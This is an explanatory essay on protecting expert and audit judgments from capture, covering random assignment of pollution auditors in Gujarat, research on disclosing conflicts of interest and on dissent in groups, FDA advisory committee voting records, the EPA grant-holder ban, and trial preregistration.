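The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012. They then needed permission from the High Court, which had created the audit scheme, and the changes took effect only in January 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, helped to fund this one. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulators can choose who audits whom, and factories pay a fixed fee, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network that ran the experiment.

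By 2019 the board had not introduced on-site back-checks. Its officials read the audit reports themselves. A former official told 3ie that the board had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable" and kept the rest for later. Nobody gave a reason for the delay, though 3ie suggest that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, could explain it. The state government had abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018, while the number of permits it had to supervise kept growing.

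India's national audit office, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined 26 of the audit reports, from 2017–18 and 2018–19. CAG's *Other important issues* (2022) found that auditors had estimated the total amount of air pollution a factory emitted in only six of the reports, and that five of those estimates were wrong because the auditors had not converted the units. Chimney readings in the audit reports did not match the board's inspections or the continuous monitors. The public could not see the reports. CAG concluded that these gaps defeated the purpose of the scheme.

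These findings do not show whether random assignment failed, because the office did not measure how often auditors lied and had no comparison group. The board had adopted the changes that a computer could carry out but postponed back-checks, which required people to visit factories. A back-check would investigate this kind of mismatch between two sets of readings.

The national government has since copied some of the scheme. The Environment Audit Rules, which India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025, require auditors to be assigned at random. They also bar auditors from having a financial interest in the company they examine or from auditing their own earlier work. But the rules also let auditors carry out audits that a company itself commissions, and don't explain how that fits with random assignment. They leave the payment of fees to later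 guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not mention conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid, which were half of what the Gujarat experiment set out to fix. In June 2026 the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, presented the audits as a way to curb illegal mining, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

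### From chimneys to scientific panels

The Gujarat results apply most directly to those who measure things for a client, such as a laboratory that tests a drug or a firm that tests an AI system. Proposals to assign AI auditors centrally would make the same first change as the experiment. The experiment had more willing auditors than it needed, which made a lottery easy to run. Where only three or four firms can do the work, a lottery offers less protection because each firm will expect to be assigned the same client again.

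A more basic difference between auditors and panels of senior scientists is how soon their work can be checked. An auditor's reading of a chimney can be checked within days, but the question of whether a chemical causes cancer may have no agreed answer for twenty years. Until then, nobody can back-check a panel's view or pay a bonus for its accuracy. An appointing authority can still back-check the parts that have answers, for example by having a second team redo a random fifth of the calculations in a panel's report or reread a sample of the studies it cites. This would catch invented or careless evidence but not a biased weighing of good evidence.

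The payment arrangement is simpler to copy. Many panels already pay members a flat fee from public funds, as the Gujarat pool did. Members' remaining financial ties usually come from consulting work or research grants outside the panel, and most institutions ask members to declare them.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure. Disclosure is easier than exclusion and keeps the expert on the panel. An audience that knows about the conflict is supposed to discount the advice accordingly.

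Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. An estimator guessed how much money a jar held and earned more for a closer guess, but saw the jar only briefly and from a distance. An adviser, who could examine the jar closely, sent the estimator a suggested value. Some advisers earned more if the estimator guessed accurately. Others earned more if the estimator guessed high, and the experimenters told only some of the estimators about this incentive.

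Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the estimator did not know about the conflict of interest, and about $24 when the estimator did, so disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice more, but by less than the advisers had added, so they ended up worse off than estimators who were not told.

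Cain and colleagues give two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate. Disclosure can also act as a moral licence, because an adviser who has warned the listener feels freer to pursue his or her own interest. The same researchers found support for both mechanisms in later experiments, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Disclosure backfired when listeners didn't discount the advice enough to offset the extra bias. It worked better when listeners could compare the biased advice with unbiased advice, which gave them some idea of how much to discount.

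A newspaper reader who learns that one member of a drug committee received $20,000 from the manufacturer cannot tell whether the money made the member slightly more favorable or decided the member's vote. A report that printed the conclusions of members with and without ties to the manufacturer side by side would at least let the reader compare them.

Findings from later studies differ on how often disclosure does harm. Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, put advisers in a market where they had reputations to protect and clients could choose between them. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Members of an official panel seldom face such competition, since the public cannot choose a different drug committee.

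Disclosure can also deter people from accepting conflicts of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. A scientist who hopes to sit on a panel may turn down a consulting contract for the same reason.

Evidence from medicine is mixed. Deck and Tracy cite a study finding that a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. The federal law that made drug companies' payments to doctors public had little effect on the average payment and concentrated the money on fewer doctors. Another study they cite found that after states required public posting of payments, doctors who had accepted less than $100 received less, and those who had accepted more than $100 received more. Publicity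 seems to have deterred doctors with little at stake but not the more committed ones.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments with encouraging results are less realistic, because disclosure works best in the laboratory when the set-up makes it unusually clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Senior scientists with industry money rarely think they are lying, and their colleagues rarely think so either. Listeners who believe an expert is sincere are likely to discount the expert's advice too little, even though sincere people can be biased.

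The coin experiments have limits as a guide to panels. The estimators had only a number to go on, while a panel member must give reasons to colleagues who have read the same studies and can object. A scientist also has a reputation to lose over decades, which should restrain the exaggeration that paid off in a single session. The agency and the public see only the panel's conclusion, so they are closer to the estimator's position. Disclosure is therefore more useful to other panel members than to the agency or the public, and it is a poor substitute for exclusion when the panel's vote decides the question.

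### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a group's preferred answer, whether or not they believe the argument. Appointing one is the simplest form of red-team review. In a 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions when they received a devil's advocate's critique with an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. The evidence was weaker for dialectical inquiry, in which someone defends a complete rival plan.

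A committee differs from a lone reader of an expert's report, however. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, compared groups of business students working on a company's strategy. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better recommendations than groups told to reach a consensus, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to keep working together. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) found the same advantage in decision quality among middle and upper-middle managers, so it does not seem limited to students.

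Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that someone assigned to disagree could have the same effect as someone who sincerely disagreed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of a devil's advocate in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). The sincere dissenter led the others to produce more and better ideas than any of the three devil's advocates did. In a companion study the same year, a devil's advocate led people to think of further arguments for what they already believed. They may have felt that they had considered the other side fairly by listening to the appointed critic.

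Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, compared real disagreement with the use of a devil's advocate among 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Real disagreement at the start reduced this tendency, and did so more effectively than a devil's advocate.

Sincere dissent can help even when the dissenter is wrong. In a 2006 experiment, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 three-person groups to make a hiring decision. Each member held different facts about the candidates, so a group could find the best candidate only by pooling them. Groups that agreed from the start on a worse candidate almost never found the best one. Groups that initially disagreed found the best candidate more often, even if none of their members had favored that candidate, because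 they discussed the facts more thoroughly.

These experiments probably understate what a good critic can do on a scientific panel. Their critics had about an hour and no special knowledge, while a panel's critic could spend weeks re-running the analysis. On the other hand, the people in the experimental groups had no history together. A young toxicologist who plays devil's advocate against the people who review her grant applications may soften her criticism, and a sincere dissenter in her position may say nothing.

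No interested party chose the critic in any of these studies. On a captured panel, whoever chose the members could also appoint a weak devil's advocate, which would let the panel claim that its conclusion had survived a challenge. Sincerity doesn't prevent capture either, since a company can easily find a scientist who believes its product is safe. The experiments support having real disagreement on a panel, but they don't show how to tell an independent dissenter from a sponsored one.

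Random selection can also leave a panel without real disagreement. If 10% of a field dissents from the majority view, a simple random draw of eleven members will include no dissenters 31% of the time. An appointing authority that wants a dissenter can reserve a seat for one or bring in outside critics who already disagree, as American intelligence did with Team B in 1976.

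## Voting records of panels with conflicted members

Agencies more often try to protect a panel by removing people than by adding critics. The FDA has screened its advisers for financial ties for decades, and it publishes transcripts that show members' votes and often their declared ties. Researchers have used these records to test whether financial ties affect votes. In the largest study, members tied only to the company whose product was under review voted for the product somewhat more often than members with no ties. But removing every member with a tie would seldom have changed a committee's recommendation.

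### How the FDA screens its advisers

Before each meeting, FDA advisers fill in a confidential form listing any investments, jobs, consulting work and grants related to the topic, including those of a spouse or dependent child. FDA staff then decide whether the meeting could affect any of these interests. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, reports that staff rely entirely on what advisers declare, because officials consider other sources unreliable or not directly relevant.

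A member with a conflict of interest normally withdraws from the meeting (recusal). But the FDA can grant a waiver if the interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect the member's work, or if the committee's need for the member outweighs the conflict. It must normally publish the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting, with its reasons and the size of the interest. The FDA can also admit someone whose relationships might only appear to be a conflict, such as a close associate of a person with a stake in the product. Ethics rules generally prevent it from publishing these authorisations.

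GAO counted 496 invitations to 17 meetings of the two committees that review opioids, between June 2018 and May 2025. The invitations led to 15 recusals, one waiver and seven authorisations. The waiver went to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two companies that competed with the maker of an injection for leg pain. Conflicts are more common among cancer specialists. The committee on cancer drugs issued 673 invitations between June 2018 and September 2024, which led to 57 recusals and 24 waivers.

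The FDA's limit on panel members' financial interests has changed over time. In the early 2000s the agency automatically excluded anyone who had more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, invested in an affected company. In 2008 it adopted an eleven-step test that included a $50,000 limit on the combined disqualifying interests of a member and the member's spouse and young children. The agency withdrew that guidance in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026, although a 2012 law required it to issue new guidance. The public can therefore see who received a waiver but not which test the agency applied. GAO recommended that the FDA publish its method and set a date for the new guidance, and the health department agreed.

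### The cap on waivers

In 2007 Congress limited how many waivers the FDA could grant. The FDA had to calculate the share of places at its 2007 meetings that had gone to members with waivers. In 2008 the share could be no more than 95% of that figure, and the limit fell by five percentage points a year to 75% in 2012. If members with waivers had filled 20% of places in 2007, for example, they could have filled at most 19% in 2008 and 15% in 2012.

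Congress removed the cap on waivers in 2012. By then the FDA was struggling to fill its committees, with vacancy rates as high as 24% that year, according to Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform*. Waivers stayed rare even without the cap. GAO reports that between zero and almost 4% of meeting participants received them each year from 2015 to 2024.

### How members with ties voted

For *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006), Peter Lurie and colleagues read the transcripts of 221 meetings held by the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the agency over disclosure. At least one member or voting consultant declared a financial tie at 73% of the meetings, and more than half of the regular members did so at 22%. Only about 1% of members' appearances ended in recusal.

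To test whether ties affected votes, the study used one question from each of the 76 meetings that had held a yes-or-no vote on a specific product. It then compared the votes of members with and without ties at the same meeting. This removes much of the effect of the product itself, since nearly everyone votes for a plainly good drug.

Members with ties to a competitor of the company whose product was under review were 20% more likely to vote for the product than members without ties. Members with ties to the company itself were no more likely to do so, but the study had only 11 meetings to test this on, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

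The result for members with ties to competitors is the opposite of what simple self-interest predicts, because a competitor gains when a committee rejects the product. The FDA concluded that members tended to vote against their financial interests, and took this as evidence against the charge that money taints the votes. Lurie and colleagues suggested instead that a tie to any drug company may indicate a friendlier attitude towards the whole industry. Their explanation seems more plausible, since someone who earns consulting fees from several companies has more reason to stay on good terms with the industry than to block one rival's drug.

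The FDA then commissioned a larger study, *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009). It added later meetings, up to early 2008, and committees on medical devices and on biological products such as vaccines, for a total of 172 votes. The differences were in the same direction as before but smaller, and most could have been due to chance. One test did find a clear difference. Members with a tie to a competitor cast 95 yes votes, compared with an average of 82.5 in repeated simulations that gave each of them the same chance of voting yes as the members without ties at that meeting.

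*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) separated members with ties only to the sponsor from members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors, which neither study above did. It also used a much larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. The odds of voting in the sponsor's favor were 1.49 times as high for members tied only to the sponsor as for members without ties. Members tied to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members without ties. The effect was largest for members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, whose odds were 4.97 times as high.

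The table compares how likely members with and without ties were to vote for a product. A value of 1 means the two groups were equally likely, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly how uncertain each estimate is.

| Study | Votes examined | Tied to the sponsor | Tied to a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | 76 product votes, 2001–2004 | 0.74 (0.39 to 1.39) | 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28) |
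| Ackerley and colleagues | 172 product votes, 2001–2008 | 0.85 (0.66 to 1.10) | 1.13 (0.98 to 1.29) |
| Pham-Kanter | 15,739 individual votes, 1997–2011 | Odds 1.49 times as high if tied to the sponsor alone; 1.16 times, which could be chance, if also tied to competitors | No detectable difference |

*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, the Milbank Quarterly's announcement of Pham-Kanter's study, reports that members who owned part of the sponsor or gave paid talks for it alone also voted more favorably. Members who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members without ties. Working for several companies may make members less dependent on any one of them, or companies may compete to hire the most respected experts, who are harder to please.

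### What removing members with ties would have changed

An odds ratio of 1.49 translates into few extra votes. If a member without ties has a 60% chance of voting yes, a member tied only to the sponsor has about a 69% chance. A committee would need about eleven such members to gain one extra yes vote on average. A member on the sponsor's advisory board would have about an 88% chance, so four of them would be enough.

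Lurie and colleagues recounted the votes without the members who had conflicts of interest. At the 43 meetings where anyone had a conflict, the margin became less favorable to the product at 31 and more favorable at eight, but the result never changed. The margin fell partly because removing anyone from a unanimous yes vote shrinks it.

In the larger sample, Ackerley and colleagues found that removing conflicted members would have changed seven of 139 results. Two tied votes would have become one approval and one rejection, and two approvals and two rejections would have become ties. Only one result would have reversed, a 9–6 vote in 2007 that the benefits of FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, exceeded its risks for children aged one to four with no history of wheezing. Removing members could not have changed the 65 unanimous votes, so the seven changes amount to about one in eleven of the 74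 contested votes.

Both counts cover only votes on specific products, so they omit one of the best-known cases, which the FDA classified as a general meeting. In 2005 a committee considered three painkillers, known as COX-2 inhibitors, that were suspected of harming the heart. Lurie and colleagues report that members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% among members without ties. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Excluding conflicted members may make little difference on average but matter a great deal when experts are closely divided and many have ties.

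The voting records therefore support a narrower rule than a ban on all ties. The FDA could exclude anyone whose only ties are to the sponsor, whether as an adviser, part-owner or speaker, and let people with modest ties to several companies vote after declaring them. This would keep more experts than a complete ban while removing the members most likely to favor the sponsor.

The FDA's best-publicised recent change, announced in April 2025, was to limit the role of employees of regulated companies as official committee members wherever the law allowed. BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'* pointed out that these representatives already had no vote and that a 1997 law required industry involvement. The title quotes Genevieve Kanter, who published the 2014 voting study under the name Pham-Kanter. Industry representatives can still influence the discussion,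 but everyone in the room knows whom they represent.

### What voting records cannot show

The FDA had removed the people with the most serious conflicts before any of these votes, so the records cannot show how those people would have voted. If screening works well, the remaining ties will look harmless, but that is not a reason to stop screening.

The records also cannot show whether payment caused a favorable vote. The company may have hired an adviser who already favored its product, which is known as industrial selection. Excluding that adviser would still make the committee less favorable, but by removing an opinion the adviser already held rather than the influence of a payment. An agency could learn more by filling some seats by lottery from qualified people with and without small financial ties. Italy's lotteries for seats on academic committees let economists measure the effect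 of personal connections in a similar way.

Recounting votes without the conflicted members also assumes that everyone else would have voted the same way in their absence. A respected member with a tie may persuade colleagues during the discussion, and removing that member's vote does not undo the persuasion. Lurie and colleagues tested whether committees with more conflicted members favored products more often and found no relationship, but their test did not measure how much each member influenced the discussion. It is also not known which votes were right, since a favorable vote for an effective drug is correct regardless of who has paid the voter.

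Screening before a vote cannot catch payments made afterward. The journal Science examined company payments to doctors who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs between 2008 and 2014. It found that many later received money or research support from drug companies. A member who hopes for such support has a motive to please the company but nothing to declare. Banning payments from the sponsor for a few years after the vote would address this more directly than a longer disclosure form.

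Financial ties are linked much more strongly to the opinions of speakers in the public part of a meeting than to members' votes, but nobody removes conflicted speakers. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies of the committees. The evidence on members' votes was mixed, but speakers with financial ties had between three and six times the odds of giving favorable testimony. Lurie and colleagues found 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a speaker to the meeting. The sponsor presumably chose patients who were pleased with its drug, so the testimony may be sincere and still give the committee a skewed sample of patients.

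Outside the FDA, authors who assess medical evidence show a similar pattern. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* (2019) describes a study of reviews on sugary drinks, in which authors with industry ties were five times as likely to report no link with weight gain. In articles on rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug suspected of causing heart attacks, authors who favored the drug were 4.3 times as likely to have financial ties as those who opposed it. Panels that write treatment guidelines rely on such reviews and articles, so their conclusions can reflect industry ties even if no panel member has any. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (2006) found that few organisations gave explicit guidance on when a panel member's financial tie becomes a conflict.

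### The shared pool

Companies and regulators want to hire the same experts. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted that drug and device makers had turned increasingly to academic researchers, and that as a result many of the experts the FDA wanted to consult had ties to the firms it regulated. Later writers called this the shared pool dilemma. A strict exclusion rule may leave an agency with advisers whom no company wanted to consult.

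The FDA paid for a study of how much expertise its advisory committees would lose by excluding members with financial conflicts of interest. Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007), in *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, scored 124 members on their years of experience, clinical practice, publications and citations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 32 members with conflict-of-interest waivers averaged 0.40 and the others averaged 0.31, a gap equivalent to about 260 extra publications, all else being equal. However, the size of a member's financial interest had no clear relationship with expertise, so excluding the members with the largest interests would not necessarily mean losing the best experts.

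They then looked for replacements for 17 members with waivers, at the four meetings in their sample with the most waivers. After about 88 hours of searching, they had a list of 70 candidates with comparable records. Many of these would have needed waivers too, and nobody asked whether they were willing to serve. They concluded that a panel without conflicts was "speculative" and that recruiting one would be slow and expensive. Yet the search took only about five hours per seat, even though the meetings were chosen because they were especially difficult. Screening and persuading the candidates would take much longer, but a few weeks' work is easily justified when a drug may reach millions of patients.

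Other evidence suggests that unconflicted experts are easier to find than the FDA has sometimes implied. In Lurie's sample, people with ties accounted for 20% or less of appearances on seven of the 16 committees. In 2008 GAO found that agency staff thought word of mouth was the best way to recruit members, though it could produce only a limited number of names. GAO also found that wider outreach might have helped. In September 2026 the FDA announced a nationwide recruitment drive to bring more scientific expertise and consumer voices onto its committees (FDA, 2026).

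The strongest evidence that exclusion can backfire comes from *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019), which found that after the 2007 law the average expertise of committee members fell sharply, while members voted for approval more often. If conflicted members had been pushing bad drugs through, approval votes should have fallen. Less expert members may be slower to spot weaknesses in a company's evidence, or companies may have brought better drugs to the committees in those years.

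Cooper and Golec's own work has a possible conflict of interest. Zuckerman points out in *FDA Panels* that Golec had earlier written a report on the subject for an institute at George Mason University that was funded by a former head of the drug company G.D. Searle. The findings may still be right, but readers should treat the funding as they would a declared tie on a committee.

How much expertise an agency loses by excluding experts with conflicts of interest depends on the field. Tens of thousands of doctors treat high blood pressure, so an agency can exclude any with ties to the manufacturer and still find enough experts. A rare cancer may have a few dozen specialists, most of whom have run company trials because nobody else funds them. US law allows a waiver that lets such specialists join the discussion but not vote.

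### Employers, causes and opinions

Some conflicts of interest come from a panel member's employer. A university may hold a large research contract with a drug company, for example, even if the professor on the panel has no part in it. US rules can treat an employer's interest as the member's own, and employers' grants and contracts made up 13% of declared conflicts, according to the Milbank Quarterly. A member in this position gains nothing directly but may not want to embarrass a company that funds colleagues' salaries.

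Patient and consumer representatives can have similar ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined whether the advocacy groups these members were active in took money from industry. At some meetings, more than half of the representatives belonged to groups that took such money, according to *Study*, an article from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff. The FDA has given less attention to these ties than to those of scientists, even though it presents these members as the voice of the public.

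Scientists disagree about whether opinions should count as conflicts. Some argue that a rule covering only money would miss capture by a school of thought, since someone who has spent thirty years defending a theory has a reputation to protect and may defend it as stubbornly as any shareholder. Others respond that selling shares removes a financial conflict, while there is no similar remedy for an opinion, and that people who know a subject well usually have opinions about it. Treating every opinion as a conflict would therefore exclude most experts. It would also help people with financial ties argue that everyone is conflicted and that their own ties are nothing special.

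The second argument is stronger for opinions in general, because an official would have to decide which opinions disqualify a person and could then remove critics one by one. A narrower rule that members should not judge their own studies or inventions avoids most of this danger, and it is justified because nobody can be expected to assess their own work impartially. Until 2007, US law barred the FDA from granting certain waivers when a drug committee was judging a member's own scientific work. For broader differences of opinion, a balanced panel is better than exclusion because it keeps the knowledge that comes with each view.

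In July 2026 an FDA panel considered whether to ease restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs popular with supporters of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Before the meeting, Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* that the panel would include people who promoted the products. FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. Fidler (2026) reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that the panel narrowly endorsed wider use of four peptides despite little evidence that they were safe or effective.

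The members may have promoted the treatment out of business interest, sincere belief or both, but in any case they had publicly taken a side before they saw the evidence presented at the meeting. An appointing authority that wanted a fair hearing could have seated equally committed sceptics or kept both groups off the panel.

### The ban on EPA grant holders

An appointing authority can also use a conflict rule to choose who stays on a panel. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists who held EPA research grants from serving on its advisory committees. He argued that people who depended on the agency for money could not advise it independently. The EPA said that members of three of its committees had received about $77 million in grants over the previous three years.

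The concern had some basis, since scientists may hesitate to criticise the office that funds their laboratory. But the EPA awarded these grants through competition and peer review, and the money did not depend on the recipients' advice. The ban also applied unevenly. It exempted state, tribal and local government agencies that received EPA grants, and it did not cover scientists paid by the industries the EPA regulates, who remained subject only to the ordinary ethics rules.

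Grant holders had to give up either the grant or the seat. Robyn Wilson, who studies risk at Ohio State University, kept her grant and lost her place on the EPA's Science Advisory Board. Pruitt chose Michael Honeycutt, the chief toxicologist of Texas's environmental agency and a critic of tighter federal limits on ozone, to chair that board. Tony Cox, a consultant whose clients had included the oil industry's trade association, became chair of the committee on air quality. Academic researchers were the most likely to hold EPA grants, so the rule changed which opinions the committees heard, even though it made no reference to members' opinions.

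Scientists and environmental groups sued the EPA. In February 2020 a federal judge in New York ruled that the agency had not given a reasoned explanation for abandoning its long-standing practice of letting grant holders serve. The federal appeals court in Washington reached a similar conclusion in April. Neither court barred agencies from ever excluding their own grant holders, so a better-argued ban might have survived. The EPA dropped the policy, which had governed appointments for more than two years. In 2025 Kennedy also cited conflicts of interest when he dismissed every member of the US vaccine committee.

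## Research projects that fixed their tests in advance

Conflict-of-interest rules govern who may judge the evidence. Researchers can also decide, before anyone has seen the results, what the evidence would have to show. Some publicly register a study's plan, and others agree on a test with people who hold the opposite view. Both methods make it harder to claim success for a weak idea, but they do much less to change the minds of experts who already disagree.

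### What researchers register

A researcher registers a study by putting a dated plan in a public archive before collecting the data. For a trial of a drug for high blood pressure, a good plan would contain:

- the hypothesis, such as that the drug prevents heart attacks in people over 60;
- the main outcome and how the researchers will measure it, such as a first heart attack within five years, confirmed from hospital records;
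- the analysis, such as a comparison of everyone assigned to the drug with everyone assigned to a placebo, including people who stopped taking their pills;
- the decision rule, such as claiming a benefit only if the whole 95% confidence interval shows a lower risk with the drug.

The plan matters because large studies measure many things. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to affect any one outcome. If the researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, they have a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. They may then persuade themselves that that outcome was the important one all along, and report it in good faith.

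Registering a plan doesn't stop a journal from rejecting the finished paper because the result is dull. The article *Registered Reports* describes a format that tries to solve this, and notes that researchers had few incentives to repeat earlier studies or report negative results. Under the format, researchers submit their introduction, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data, while reviewers can still ask for a better design. If the reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as a second review confirms that the researchers followed the plan. The researchers can add other analyses but must label them as unplanned.

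### Heart trials before and after registration

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements against heart and circulatory disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing the results, but none of the earlier ones.

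Twelve of the 25 later trials found a benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If investigators had been free to choose a main outcome after the trial, between 48% and 56% of the 25 trials could have reported success, depending on whether the two successful trials were among the twelve. That is close to the earlier rate. Seven of the 30 earlier papers had not specified a main outcome.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the drop. The share of trials using a placebo hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after), so a shift toward comparing new drugs with effective older ones, which are harder to beat, is unlikely to explain it. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. Better routine care is a more plausible explanation, because a new drug adds less when patients are already doing well.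 The NHLBI was also more directly involved in running the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin therefore did not conclude that registration caused the drop.

The drop in the success rate remains when their list is limited to trials whose main outcome was death or an event such as a stroke. About seven of 14 such earlier trials succeeded, compared with one of 21 later ones. This comparison matters because about half of all the earlier trials, but only four of the later ones, measured things such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which are easier to change than the death rate.

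The timing of registration is a bigger problem for the comparison. Eighteen of the 25 later trials began before the public registry opened in 2000, so they registered partway through. Registering late could still have stopped investigators from switching outcomes once they knew the results, but it is a weaker safeguard than registering before the first patient enrols.

Null results can also become more common for other reasons. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* covers 35 fertility trials in leading medical journals. The share without a significant result rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025, long after those journals began requiring registration. The first figure comes from only five trials, but trials also became much larger over the period, and larger trials are less likely to succeed by luck.

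### Positive results in psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested a hypothesis. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% figure is implausible as a record of all the studies psychologists ran. If every hypothesis were true and every study had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, only 80% of studies would give a positive result. The 44% figure is close to the expected rate if half the hypotheses were true, with the same chance of detection and a 5% false positive rate.

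Some of the gap may come from the choice of topic. Many early registered reports repeated older studies, which researchers often do because they doubt the original finding. Scheel and colleagues still suggest that registered reports reduced both journals' preference for positive results and the use of analyses that produce false positives. The format would help an expert panel with both problems, since a panel that reads only ordinary papers sees mostly positive results.

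### Switched outcomes

Registration works only if researchers do it on time and somebody compares the paper with the plan. *The proportion of randomized controlled trials that inform clinical practice* reports that 93 of 125 trials were registered no later than 30 days after they started, so about a quarter were late.

Researchers who do register their main outcome in time may still report a different one, which is called outcome switching. Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, examined 323 trials. Only 147 had registered a clear main outcome before the trial ended, and 46 of those published a different one. They could judge the effect of the switch in 23 cases, and in 19 of these it favored a statistically significant result.

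In *COMPare*, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 new trials in five leading medical journals against their plans. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes on average, and each added about five outcomes without saying that they were new. The team sent correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Editors at one of the journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, replied that outcomes chosen in advance are sometimes poor ones. This is a good reason to let researchers change an outcome, but they can still disclose the change. An expert panel could protect itself cheaply by having its staff compare every important study with its registration.

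### Registering the standard that a panel will apply

Even when every study is registered, a panel still has to choose how to weigh them together. Suppose a panel has forty studies on whether a food additive harms the liver, all registered and honestly reported. Its members can still decide, after reading the results, whether animal studies count, how long a study must last and what to do when studies conflict. A captured panel could choose whichever rules produced the answer it wanted.

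A registered evidence standard would fix those rules first. It would specify which kinds of study count, how large an effect matters, how the panel will combine conflicting results, and which results lead to a verdict of "yes", "no" or "not yet known". The panel needs the third option because without it, the panel will treat missing evidence as support for one side.

The FDA changed the basis of its decision on aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after its advisory committee had voted. One of two identical trials had failed to show that the drug slowed patients' decline. In November 2020, none of the committee's 11 members agreed that the other, favorable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved it the following June because it cleared amyloid plaques from the brain, but the agency had not asked the committee to vote on that basis. The agency may have had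 good reasons for the change, but a standard registered before the trials would have shown whether clearing plaques was supposed to count toward approval.

Once a standard decides the outcome, interested parties will try to influence whoever writes it. A tobacco company could have happily accepted a registered standard that required a randomised trial before anyone declared that smoking causes cancer, since no researcher could ethically run one. An opponent of a technology could ask for proof that it will never cause harm, which no study can supply.

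Numbers can have the same effect in less obvious ways. If a drug kills one patient in a thousand, a trial of 500 people has a 61% chance of ending with no deaths from the drug. With 3,000 people, the chance falls to 5%. The strictness of a standard that requires only "no deaths caused by the drug" therefore depends on how large the trial must be. The regulated party has the most to gain from writing such details itself, as AI companies do when they publish their own risk thresholds.

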